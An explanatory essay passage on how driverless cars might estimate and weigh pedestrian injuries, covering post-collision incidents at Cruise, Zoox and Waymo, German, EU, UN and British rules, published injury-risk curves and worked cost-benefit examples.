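The engineers who write the rule still have to weigh injuries, because moving has advantages too. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Suppose $p$ is the chance that someone is under the car and $H_{\text{drag}}$ the harm value of dragging them, while $q$ is the chance that staying causes another crash and $H_{\text{crash}}$ its harm value. On these risks alone, moving is better only if

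$$p\,H_{\text{drag}}<q\,H_{\text{crash}}.$$

With invented values of 0.8 for $H_{\text{drag}}$, 0.5 per cent for $q$ and 0.3 for $H_{\text{crash}}$, the car should stay unless the chance that someone is trapped is below about 0.19 per cent, or 1 in 530. The chance is probably higher than that after any unexplained impact with something small. A fixed rule will therefore often give the same answer as the full calculation, and it depends less on an uncertain estimate.

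The two approaches differ in less common situations. When the Cruise car came to rest, one of its tyres was on at least one of the woman's legs. A rule would keep the car there until somebody intervened. Software that estimated her injuries might calculate that rolling back a few centimetres would help her, but moving might also make her injuries worse. No sensor on the car could measure the tyre's effect on her leg. In a case like this, leaving the decision to rescuers is probably better than a more detailed calculation or an automatic movement.

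### Zoox and the fallen scooter rider

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had a related problem in San Francisco on 8 May 2025. One of its cars, with nobody inside, had stopped before a right turn. According to the crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, an electric scooter rider hit the car's right rear side and fell beside it. The car then started to move, but stopped without touching the rider again. The rider had minor injuries from the first contact and, as NBC Miami reports, declined medical attention.

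Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the movement to a tracking failure. When the car was stationary, about to set off or moving slower than 0.5 m/s (1.8 km/h), its software could stop detecting a person lying in certain places right next to it, and the car could then drive off. The recall covered 270 vehicles. According to Carrier Management (2025), the fix improves tracking of nearby pedestrians and prevents the car from moving when someone is close.

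Zoox's block depends on where a person is, so it works equally well for someone who is hurt and someone who has bent down to tie a shoelace. Cruise's software had to classify the collision before it could select the right response. Zoox's block doesn't require that step, but it fails if the car can't detect the person.

Zoox also had a parallel system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff. The company cites it as one reason the fault wasn't a danger at higher speeds. Alerting staff is a weaker safeguard than preventing the car from moving, because the car can move before anyone has looked at the pictures. The filing doesn't say whether that system registered the scooter's impact.

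### People, and a cat, under stopped cars

On 6 December 2025, a robotaxi hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, a city in central China, and trapped one of them underneath. Zhang identifies the operator as Hellobike in *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou*. In *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*, Zhou and Lin describe online footage of the car stopped at a crosswalk while bystanders and police lifted it off the victim. A car should stay still once someone is under it, but the footage doesn't establish whether this one had moved after the impact. The police commissioned technical tests of the vehicle, and the AI Incident Database lists the local service as still suspended.

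A fatal crash in Dallas, reported in August 2026, began much like Cruise's. In *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, Alvarez (2026) reports that another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo, which slowed down. Cruise's staff had dismissed this sequence as far-fetched.

A Waymo car killed a cat in San Francisco in late 2025, showing a gap in detection that could also affect people. TribLive reports that the cat stayed under the stopped car for several seconds before the car pulled away and crushed it, and that a woman was crouching beside the car trying to coax the cat out. A small child who had crawled under the car might have been just as hard to detect. The woman's being so close should also have been a reason to wait, whatever was beneath the car.

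After the collision in Santa Monica, a remote worker made some of the decisions. According to the NTSB, the worker, who was in Michigan, called the emergency number and later directed the Waymo to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. A person who can talk to witnesses and watch the child walk away has better evidence about injury than an impact sensor provides, but this only helps if the car waits.

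### What regulators require after a collision

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies in the United States to report such collisions. Waymo's stated reason for filing its Santa Monica report, in the copy published by Platform Aeronaut, was that a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user, so the duty applied even though the girl's injuries were minor. The order covers what the company must disclose and doesn't prescribe whether the car should stay still.

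Recalls affect the car's movements more directly. NHTSA was already investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians when the company filed its recall, and both Cruise and Zoox treated starting to move near a fallen person as a safety defect. But each recall corrects one fault in one company's software, and neither sets a general standard for how long a car must wait or who may allow it to move again.

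California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. One of its complaints was that Cruise hadn't disclosed the car's attempt to pull over, which it said "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. They intended to rely on the full video to show it to officials, but poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The firm found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive the officials, but called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

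## What the law asks a car to weigh

Cruise and Zoox changed their software after people had been hit, but in Germany a manufacturer has to meet a legal requirement about harm before a driverless car may operate on public roads. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes the amendment as the first national framework for such cars. Section 1e of the amended Act requires the car to have an accident-avoidance system and sets conditions for how that system deals with harm it can't prevent.

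### Three clauses in the German Road Traffic Act

The conditions come from the government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). In English they are roughly as follows:

- (a) The system aims to avoid and reduce damage.
- (b) If the car can't avoid harming one or another of several different legal interests, the system takes their importance into account, and protecting human life has the highest priority.
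- (c) If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system provides for no further weighting by personal characteristics.

A legal interest (*Rechtsgut*) is something the law protects, such as life, health or property.

Clause (a) requires the software to do something about a collision it can't prevent. Uber's emergency rule in Tempe would probably have failed, because the car slowed only gently in that situation. A fixed rule to brake as hard as possible before any impact would probably pass. Slower impacts do less damage whatever the car hits, so the software wouldn't need to identify what was in front of the car.

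Clause (b) requires more. The software has to establish that some harm is unavoidable, work out what the car would hit on each remaining path, and identify the legal interest at stake on each. If the choice is between an empty box and a child, labeling each accurately is enough for the last step.

Clause (c) is the easiest to satisfy, since software that never estimates anyone's age or sex can't use them. The clause doesn't settle whether the car may endanger one person to spare five, because the number of people on a path isn't a personal characteristic.

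Another provision in the same section requires the software to assess danger to people. A technical supervisor, who oversees the car remotely, can tell it to carry out a manoeuvre. The car must check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger road users or bystanders. An ordinary collision check could do this without estimating injuries.

The act formally regulates how the car's software weighs harms, but gives the authorities few ways to check this. The manufacturer carries out a risk assessment and makes a binding declaration that the car meets the conditions. The owner must store data about accidents and near-accidents, including position, speed, acceleration and software version. The list doesn't include how the software classified an object or ranked the possible collisions. An investigator could therefore reconstruct what the car did and still not know whether the software had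 given a child priority over a box. The transport ministry can issue more detailed technical requirements, according to the Library of Congress's summary of the law (2021).

### Whether putting people before property is enough

The simplest way to implement clause (b) is a fixed order of priority in which the software always hits property rather than a person. The software can follow this order without assigning a value to harm, but the order doesn't settle every choice.

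| The car has to choose between | Does "people before property" settle it? |
|---|---|
| A child and an empty box | Yes, the car hits the box |
| One pedestrian at 10 km/h and another at 50 km/h | No, both are people |
| A pedestrian at 10 km/h and an occupied car at 60 km/h | Only if the software treats the car as property, which could get its occupants killed |
| Certain damage to an empty van and a one-in-a-million chance of touching a pedestrian | Yes, the car hits the van |

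The choice between the two pedestrians matters most legally, because life and health are different legal interests. A collision at 10 km/h mainly threatens a pedestrian's health, while one at 50 km/h may well threaten their life. The interest at stake therefore depends on impact speed, so the software can't determine it from the label "pedestrian" alone. To put life before health, as the clause requires, the software needs some measure of how severe the injury would be.

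Even the Munich planner's harm value doesn't distinguish fatal injuries from other serious ones, so it isn't quite the right measure. A designer could add a separate curve for the probability of death.

A manufacturer could argue that the clause only requires the system to take the importance of the interests "into account". The clause contains no number or method that an authority could use to reject a coarse ranking, so a fixed order plus hard braking may be enough to get a permit, although it leaves some of the choices the clause describes to chance.

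The van shows why the order can't govern ordinary driving. Every moving car puts people at some small risk, so software that put avoiding even the slightest risk to people above everything else would never let the car move. Clause (b) doesn't have this problem because it covers only unavoidable harm. For all other driving, designers still need a limit on acceptable risk or a way to trade risk against progress.

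### The ethics commission and the European expert group

The German clauses go back to an ethics commission that the transport minister appointed in 2016. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, and they worked for ten months, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Their rules appear in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), from the transport ministry (BMVI).

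The commission wanted cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. It also ruled out distinguishing between people in unavoidable accidents by personal features, which a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, lists as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. The commission rejected setting one victim off against another, but thought that programming a car to reduce the number of injured people could be justified.

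The legislators changed some of the commission's proposals. The commission put any personal injury above property damage, but the act gives the highest priority only to human life and leaves health to be weighed with other interests. The clause on personal characteristics omits the commission's list, and none of the three clauses mentions the number of victims.

In the TUM interview, the interviewer asks Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, whether a car should hit a child or an older person if it must hit one of them. The headline gives his position as "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". The ban stops programmers from choosing by age, but the car in this case will still hit someone. Which person it hits will depend on other criteria that programmers choose, such as impact speed, collision probability or the order in which the software happens to check the paths.

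In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission focused instead mainly on how cars distribute risk in everyday driving. Pedestrians and cyclists are more exposed to injury than people in cars, and the group recommended that automated cars adapt their behaviour to reduce this inequality instead of expecting vulnerable road users to adapt to the cars. It thought a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash could be ethical if it followed from the same continuous distribution of risk. The Munich planner is similar in that it has no separate procedure for dilemmas. The recommendations aren't binding, but they cover ordinary driving, such as passing a cyclist, while the German clauses (b) and (c) apply only in the last moments before a crash.

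### The European Union's regulation

Some of both approaches appears in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on fixed routes between two points, and automated parking. Its second annex contains the requirements that bear on injury:

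- In normal traffic, the car must adapt to safety risks and give the highest priority to protecting human life.
- It must anticipate danger from pedestrians and cyclists, including those hidden from view.
- In an emergency, it must try to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise the risks to its occupants and to other road users.
- If it can't avoid putting one life or another at risk, it must not weight people by personal characteristics.
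- It must not subordinate the lives of people outside to those of people inside.
- Its strategy for avoiding or softening collisions "should" take into account how vulnerable the road users are.

The priority for human life applies in ordinary driving here, so this rule is broader than the German one. The fifth requirement rules out a planner like the "selfish" one the Munich team built for comparison, at least where lives are at stake. None of the six requirements calls for a harm value. A manufacturer could account for vulnerability with wider gaps and lower speeds around pedestrians and cyclists.

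The regulation covers both internal weighing and results. The ban on weighting and the rule about people outside limit how the software may rank people, while the requirement to avoid foreseeable collisions concerns what the car does. The manufacturer must also give the approval authority an outline of the software architecture and explain how it determined the system's logic, so the authority has more to examine than the car's behaviour. The car must record the start of every emergency response, with the reason "as appropriate". (After an accident it must also aim to stop, and can't resume normal driving until its own checks or an operator confirm that it is in a safe state.)

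A ban on weighting is much easier to enforce on a planner that scores its options with a written formula than on a learned planner. If human drivers in the training data give children more room than adults, the network may learn to do the same in an emergency. Its designers could truthfully declare that they had not provided for any weighting by age. A tester would have to run the network through many simulated emergencies, changing only the people's ages, to find out whether it had learned to weight by age anyway.

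*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the requirements above unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The parking system must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path, and must keep a safe distance based on the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user it can detect and react to. In one test, somebody places such an object near the parked car, and the car must not start moving.

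The parking rules regulate only results. They account for a child's size because small people are harder to detect, and they would work the same way if children could not be injured. The manufacturer also specifies the smallest relevant object, so the distances for a system that can't detect a crawling toddler could be set for someone larger, unless the authority objects.

### The United Nations and British rules

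On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first such global regulations. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft regulation, No. 185, on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it would count as adopted and enter into force after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

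The forum's experts drafted No. 185 together with a global technical regulation intended for a separate international agreement. Under the draft global regulation, a car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when it can't avoid one it "shall aim to mitigate its severity", as quoted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. The requirement to reduce severity would rule out Uber's gentle slowing. But the quoted wording refers to the severity of the collision and doesn't specify whose injuries count, so a manufacturer could satisfy it with hard braking alone.

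According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the car is safe enough) and on-road monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. They regulate results and company procedures, but let the manufacturer decide how the software weighs harms. One benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs records that the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply this benchmark. They could compare the car with a simulated reference driver, as Waymo did after the Santa Monica collision, or assess the car's behaviour directly.

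Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same benchmark. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for judging whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall. Because this standard is about results, two cars with equally good safety records would meet it equally well, even if one calculated harm and the other only avoided objects.

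A standard for results is easier to check against injury records than a ban on certain weights, but average risk can fall while one group's risk rises. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 10 occupants and 10 pedestrians over some distance, and automated cars seriously injure 4 occupants and 12 pedestrians over the same distance. The total falls from 20 to 16, although pedestrians are worse off. Such a fleet might pass or fail in Britain, depending on whether the principles treat pedestrians separately. The EU's rule against putting occupants' safety ahead of the safety of people outside the car is aimed at this kind of trade, but it applies to choices within the software and doesn't limit the fleet's total injuries.

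### Whether fragility is a personal characteristic

A pedestrian is more likely than a car occupant to be seriously injured in the same collision. A planner that gives the pedestrian a higher harm value for that reason might seem to weight people by a personal characteristic, which both German and EU law forbid when lives are at stake.

For pedestrians in general, this objection is weak. Being on foot describes where someone is at that moment, and the same person may be a pedestrian in the morning and a passenger in the afternoon. The EU regulation also places its ban on weighing personal characteristics two sentences before its recommendation on vulnerability, in the same rules for emergencies. If the ban covered being on foot, it would contradict that recommendation.

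Weighing a child's fragility is harder to defend, because it comes from the child's body. Suppose a car must hit either an adult or a child, and would hit the child slightly more slowly. Accounting for the child's age alone can change whom the car hits. With invented numbers, the adult's harm value is 0.30. A curve fitted to people of all ages gives 0.28 for the child, so the car hits the child. A curve fitted to children gives 0.36, so the car hits the adult.

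One defence of the children's curve is that the planner gives a serious injury the same weight whoever suffers it, and only predicts that a collision is more likely to seriously injure a child. The same method would favour a frail 80-year-old over a healthy 30-year-old, so it doesn't rank people by how many years they have left. On this view, an accurate prediction of injury doesn't treat some lives as more valuable, which is what the law forbids.

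The commission's list is the main argument against this view. It includes physical constitution as well as age, and fragility is part of physical constitution. A planner with separate curves would also repeatedly shift danger onto robust people because of their bodies. The act doesn't repeat the list, but it bans any further weighting "on the basis of" personal characteristics, and a court could easily find that a choice reversed by age alone involves such weighting. Under the present wording, a manufacturer would take a considerable legal risk by using a children's curve to choose between two lives.

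The German clause and the EU ban cover only unavoidable choices between lives. Outside those choices the legal problem largely disappears, so designers may use a child's fragility to set speeds and distances. For example, a car that slows from 30 to 20 km/h beside a playground because children are fragile isn't endangering anyone else by doing so. Designers could then have the car switch to a curve for people in general whenever protecting one person would endanger another. It is hard to decide when to switch, because a planner that weighs small risks to several people at once makes such trades all the time, for example when it moves away from a child on the pavement and towards an oncoming cyclist.

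Wheelchair users are hard to classify under this distinction. The EU regulation names them, alongside cyclists and pedestrians, among the road users that a car must detect and respond to, and its sentence on vulnerability also applies to them. But people usually use wheelchairs because of their physical constitution, which the German commission said a car must ignore in an unavoidable accident. A manufacturer could give wheelchair users the same harm curve as everyone else without a vehicle around them, but this would underestimate their injuries if they are hurt more easily.

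## What a car would need in order to weigh injuries

An injury estimate would matter far more often in ordinary driving than in rare choices between two lives. Suppose an automated car is about to pass a van parked at the kerb, and someone behind the van might step out too close for the car to brake in time. The car can pass at 25 mph (40 km/h) or slow to 8 mph (13 km/h), which adds six seconds to the trip. Assume the estimated chance of hitting a pedestrian is 0.1 per cent at either speed. Slowing down usually lowers that chance as well as the severity of any injury, but keeping the chance equal isolates the effect of severity.

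For the harm value, the car can use a published injury curve. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted one to 202 crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. For an average adult and a vehicle of average height, the probability of a serious injury (MAIS3+) at an impact speed of $v$ km/h is

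$$H(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,0.460-0.091\,(v-42.79)}}.$$

This gives 33 per cent at 25 mph and 4 per cent at 8 mph.

A planner needs a common unit to compare injuries with lost time, and the table uses seconds of delay. One planner has an assumed flat penalty of 1,000,000 seconds (nearly 12 days) for any collision, and the other has the same assumed penalty for a serious injury.

| | Pass at 25 mph | Pass at 8 mph |
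|---|---|---|
| Collision probability | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harm value | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Delay | 0 | 6 |
| Total cost with a flat penalty | 1,000 | 1,006 |
| Total cost with a harm value | 333 | 46 |

With the flat penalty, the faster plan scores better by six seconds, and raising the penalty doesn't change that because it adds the same amount to both plans. With the harm value, the slower plan scores better as long as a serious injury counts as worse than about 5.7 hours of delay.

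### Whether the object is a person, and how likely the collision is

Suppose the sensors detect part of a shape behind the van, and the software gives it a 20 per cent chance of being a person and an 80 per cent chance of being a bin. A planner that keeps only the more likely label would set the harm value to zero and pass at 25 mph. If it keeps both possibilities, the harm value at 25 mph is a fifth of 0.33, or 0.067. Slowing down then adds six seconds to the trip and removes risk equivalent to 59 seconds of delay.

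A planner that weighs injury therefore has to treat an uncertain object as possibly a person. Uber's software in Tempe instead ignored unidentified objects unless they were directly in the car's path. Other systems have done part of what is needed. One of the pipelines that Shah and colleagues tested passes on the probability of each label, and Cruise's software treated anything small that it had hit as a vulnerable road user. But none of the planners described so far calculates harm before a collision using the probability that an object is a person.

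The collision probabilities also have to be calibrated, so that events the software rates at 0.1 per cent happen about one time in a thousand. As with the probabilities in Google's patent, this is hard to check. Confirming that rate to within about 20 per cent would take roughly 100 collisions with real pedestrians, so developers have to rely on near misses and simulations. No published planner appears to have passed such a check, and the Eindhoven researchers found the Munich planner's prediction network overconfident.

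### Injury curves for children, old people and low speeds

The curve used above is one of the best available for US roads, but it has two gaps that matter in the parked-van case. Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16, and they had little data at low speeds. The middle half of the crashes happened at 19 to 61 km/h, so 13 km/h is well below most of the evidence.

The curve covers old people better. Its full formula includes age, and for a 75-year-old the probability of serious injury is 56 per cent at 25 mph and 10 per cent at 8 mph. It also includes the height of the bonnet's front edge, which a car's own software can easily know. At 27 mph, a car of median height has a 30 per cent chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian and a pickup truck of median height has a 62 per cent chance, according to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary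 of the study. (Monfort and Mueller's text gives 67 per cent for an average vehicle at 30 mph. This looks like a slip, since both their formula and the summary give about 50.)

Estimates of injury risk also depend on which curve is used. In *Target setting for high severity collisions*, published by Waymo, models based on German crashes give a pedestrian hit at 34 km/h a 10 per cent risk of serious injury. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 10 per cent risk at 24 km/h and 22 per cent at 34 km/h. They suspect that taller American vehicles explain much of the difference between the countries. A company that used a German curve for a fleet of SUVs in Texas could therefore underestimate injuries by half.

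Crash tests can fill in some of what the records lack about children. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* describes a 133 kg service robot driving into the head of a child dummy. At 3.3 mph the measured accelerations were very low, but at 6.9 mph they corresponded to a 14 per cent probability of serious injury. The adult curve gives about 3 per cent at that speed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a robot hitting a child's head is a different collision from a car hitting an adult's legs, but they are a reason not to assume that 8 mph is nearly harmless for a small child.

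### An exchange rate between injury and delay

The figure of 1,000,000 seconds in the worked example was invented, but governments publish real values for injuries and delay. To judge road projects and safety rules, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million in 2025 prices. This is the total value of many small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death prevented. Its *TIGER BCA Resource Guide* values an AIS 3 injury at 0.105 of a death, which is now about $1.5 million. For delay, Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists values of $22.85 and $29.15 per vehicle per hour.

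At these prices, the six-second delay costs four or five cents, while slowing down prevents about $440 of expected injury. One serious injury costs as much as roughly six to seven years of delay to one vehicle. The true figure should be higher, because MAIS3+ also includes worse injuries and deaths.

Officials already trade safety against travel time. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes that rules to improve safety sometimes slow travel. Officials therefore have an exchange rate between the two for public spending, but no regulator has set one for a car's planner, and the companies described so far haven't published theirs.

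### After contact, and before release

A car that weighs injuries also needs to keep a lasting record of a person it might injure. Cruise's car seems to have lacked such a record, and neither Cruise nor Zoox describes one in its public filings.

Testing is further along. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) combines computer simulations with results from real tests, then estimates injuries from the speeds at which collisions still occur, using separate curves for cyclists and pedestrians. Engineers could evaluate a harm-based planner in the same way, although these curves rely on injury grades recorded by police rather than medical diagnoses.

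*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) works backwards from an impact speed to the shortest lapse that could cause it, then assigns the crash a severity class. But its speed ranges are for belted front-seat occupants of a car that rear-ends another, and they put impacts at up to 19 km/h in the lowest class. A pedestrian hit at 19 km/h has about a 7 per cent chance of serious injury on the IIHS curve, so a test built for occupants could pass a car that is dangerous to pedestrians.

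The standard track test for hidden pedestrians has a different weakness. In the version by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a child dummy moves out from behind a large parked vehicle at 5 km/h. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out that young children can run twice as fast, and that such tests measure how promptly a car reacts but don't specify how much it should slow down beforehand. In the parked-van example, only slowing down beforehand helps. To test this, track engineers would have to record the car's speed before the dummy appears and time the dummy to match a car that may be approaching very slowly.

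### Choosing the least harmful collision

A car has to do more when it can no longer avoid a crash. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, study a car approaching a T-junction where a truck has blocked the road. Their software has to recognise that the danger is high, predict the loss each manoeuvre would cause, and pick one. It can steer round the truck, slide round it in a controlled skid or, as a last resort, skid so that the car strikes a glancing blow instead of hitting the truck head-on. The car then has to carry out the manoeuvre at the limit of its tyres' grip.

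Their scale of losses runs from an annoyed customer at level 1 to a death at level 7. Level 6 covers every injury short of death, from a bruise to a broken spine. Software that used only these levels could choose damage to the vehicle over an injury, but it couldn't choose the milder of two nonfatal injuries. In the simulations, the team estimates impact severity from relative speed, which is a finer measure than the levels but isn't a probability of injury.

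The fine-grained part of the study covers 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision on a dry road. Braking alone avoided the truck in 45 per cent of them, and steering manoeuvres raised this to 81 per cent. The average impact speed fell from 18.9 to about 9 km/h. That average seems to count avoided collisions as zeros, so much of the improvement probably comes from preventing crashes rather than making them less severe.

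The car could make the crash milder but not avoid it in only 22 of the 1,165 combinations (1.9 per cent). Arab and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the junction, where a car with enough room to slow down usually also has enough room to steer past. The percentage is a share of a grid of test cases and doesn't measure how often those cases occur in traffic. It also wouldn't apply to a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car, because braking can then reduce the impact speed even when there is no room to swerve. Still, the result suggests that choosing among unavoidable crashes may matter less than driving more slowly beforehand.

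Even these results assume that the car's sensors and software locate every object correctly. Arab and colleagues warn that if the software predicts the losses wrongly, the car may respond too gently. If it misjudges severity, the car may brake or swerve hard unnecessarily, and someone behind may run into it. Their design includes a state for after a crash, in which the car alerts the emergency services and switches on its hazard lights, but it has no record of an injured person.

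### When errors in probability outweigh harm

Collision probabilities are much less certain than injury curves, so calculating harm could add false precision. Whether it does depends on how much the possible impacts differ.

In the parked-van example, the harm values differ by a factor of about eight. The faster plan would have the lower risk only if the planner had misjudged one probability relative to the other by more than that factor. If the choice were between 25 and 23 mph, the harm values would be 0.33 and 0.27, and a relative error of about a quarter would reverse the ranking. The objection is therefore much stronger when the harm values are close.

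Some errors also cancel out when the car compares the two plans. Both depend on the same guess about whether someone will step out from behind the van, so an estimate that is ten times too high affects both. The error can still distort the comparison between collision risk and delay. But if the car treats a collision as equivalent to 1,000,000 seconds of delay, slowing down is worthwhile as long as the real chance of a collision is above 0.002 per cent, a fiftieth of the estimate.

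Errors are less likely to cancel when the car has to divide risk between different people. It may have tracked a cyclist on one side for ten seconds and detected a pedestrian on the other only a moment ago. The planner should then require a large difference in harm before it shifts risk from one to the other. A flat penalty has the same problem, because the planner still multiplies it by the same uncertain probabilities.

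### The cyclist with a helmet

Suppose a car can't avoid hitting one of two cyclists, and the speed and probability of impact are the same for both. Hitting the cyclist with a helmet has a harm value of 0.20, and hitting the one without has a value of 0.30 (both figures are invented). A planner that minimises harm steers towards the cyclist with the helmet, which puts the person who took more care in more danger. Goodall and the philosopher Patrick Lin have both discussed versions of this problem.

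This can happen even without a dilemma, when the car passes a single cyclist. A helmet lowers the cyclist's harm value, which would let the planner choose a higher speed or a smaller gap. The cyclist would then lose some of the helmet's protection so that the car's passengers could have a shorter journey.

A designer can prevent both by using one curve for all cyclists, as the Munich planner does for people without a vehicle around them. The British steering system in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* holds both the pedestrian's age and the type of vehicle constant, partly to keep the ethics simple. Either approach makes the injury estimates less accurate, because the software ignores something that it could detect and that affects the injury.

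Shared curves still leave the problem between groups. People in a car are better protected than a pedestrian, so a harm-minimising planner will often steer towards the occupied car. This seems easier to accept than steering towards particular car models because they have the best crash ratings, since motor vehicles create most of the danger and a pedestrian can't buy comparable protection. A limit on the risk to any one person, like the Munich planner's, at least restricts how much danger the car can move onto someone because they are well protected.

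### A written price as evidence in court

If a company writes down what an injury is worth, lawyers can quote it. American courts often judge negligence by asking whether the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. *Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this calculation for automated cars.

In their example, a speeding car hits a child who has run after a ball on a quiet residential street. They compare the cost of what the car did (9,000) with the cost of what a reasonable automated car would have done (37,000), so the burden of the precaution is 28,000. The expected loss combines a 60 per cent chance of death, a 25 per cent chance of serious injury and a 15 per cent chance of no accident:

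$$0.6\times1{,}869{,}000+0.25\times162{,}000+0.15\times7{,}100=1{,}162{,}965.$$

The burden is far smaller than the loss, so the car's maker could be liable. On a busy highway, an abrupt stop could kill the car's own passengers, which raises the burden to 1,878,000. This exceeds the expected loss of 868,190, so under the method, the accident counts as unforeseeable.

For the parked van, the same test compares five cents of delay with about $440 of expected injury at official US prices. If the car's records contained those figures and it had passed at 25 mph anyway, the company would have a hard time in court. A jury might also dislike that the company had priced injuries at all.

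Leaving out the harm value wouldn't remove this risk. Kraus and colleagues base their calculation on how a reasonable car would behave, so an expert witness could do it even if the car's planner never did. The company would then have to explain why it ignored a published injury curve. A harm value set by a regulator would probably help, because the company could point to a public standard instead of its own judgement. The method is still a proposal, and Kraus and colleagues list how to calculate burden and how to define a reasonable car among the unsolved problems.

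### Caution that stops the car

A car that slows down for everyone who might be hurt may hardly move. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car that passes parked vehicles as if someone were about to step out from behind each one. Even without worst-case assumptions, it had to slow down dramatically. They also find that under Mobileye's rules, a car may have to drive slower than 10 km/h near hidden areas to avoid being responsible for a collision, although Mobileye elsewhere calls such driving too defensive.

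Even with a price on harm, a car must estimate very small probabilities. At official US prices, a six-second delay is worth it if the chance of a collision at either speed is greater than about one in ten million. How well the car estimates such chances determines whether it creeps past every van or only past vans near a school. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't decide alone which possibilities a car may ignore, and that the public hasn't yet agreed on how much risk is acceptable.

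Pedestrians can also take advantage of a car that always gives way. They learn to walk in front of it, and it can get stuck, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a possible solution on a real vehicle. When the vehicle and a pedestrian are due to reach the same point at about the same time, the software chooses at random between full and half speed. The chance of slowing down rises as they get closer but never reaches 100 per cent, so the pedestrian can't be sure that the vehicle will yield.

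The software works out these chances by weighing seconds of delay against a clash, which Soni and Fox set as equal to 100 seconds of delay. The 27 people who crossed behaved as if a clash were only as bad as about three seconds of delay. That figure can't be used to weigh injuries, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, a person on board could cut its power at any moment, and a "clash" included merely coming too close. Nobody was hit, and the three people who forced an emergency stop said they had been testing the operator.

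The experiment gave every clash the same penalty. A harm value could make this kind of negotiation safer, because the car could creep forward while avoiding any speed at which contact would be dangerous. This requires an injury curve that is accurate at speeds near zero, but the IIHS curve gives a 1.3 per cent chance of serious injury even at a standstill.

### Whether simpler rules would save more people

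Simple measures that don't require a car to estimate anyone's injury have already been linked to fewer injuries on real roads. Monfort and Mueller cite a study in which cars with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians had a 27 per cent lower rate of pedestrian crashes and a 30 per cent lower injury rate than cars without it. The braking made no difference on roads with limits of 50 mph or more. They also cite a review of 40 European cities where crashes, injuries and deaths fell after the cities introduced 30 km/h limits.

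A rule would also be enough for the parked van. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) recommends a maximum of 10 mph on British roads with especially many pedestrians or cyclists, or where people are especially vulnerable. A car that followed this limit would pass the van at close to 8 mph. Engineers can check such a rule far more easily than a chain of estimated probabilities.

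But the rule comes from injury curves. The foundation notes that most studies define a safe speed by a 10 per cent risk of a fatal or serious injury. A harm value in the planner would help where a single limit fits badly, for example when a tall pickup and a low hatchback pass the same van, or when slowing down for one person puts another at risk. For most streets, the evidence currently favours lower speeds and reliable braking, with a harm value as a possible addition.

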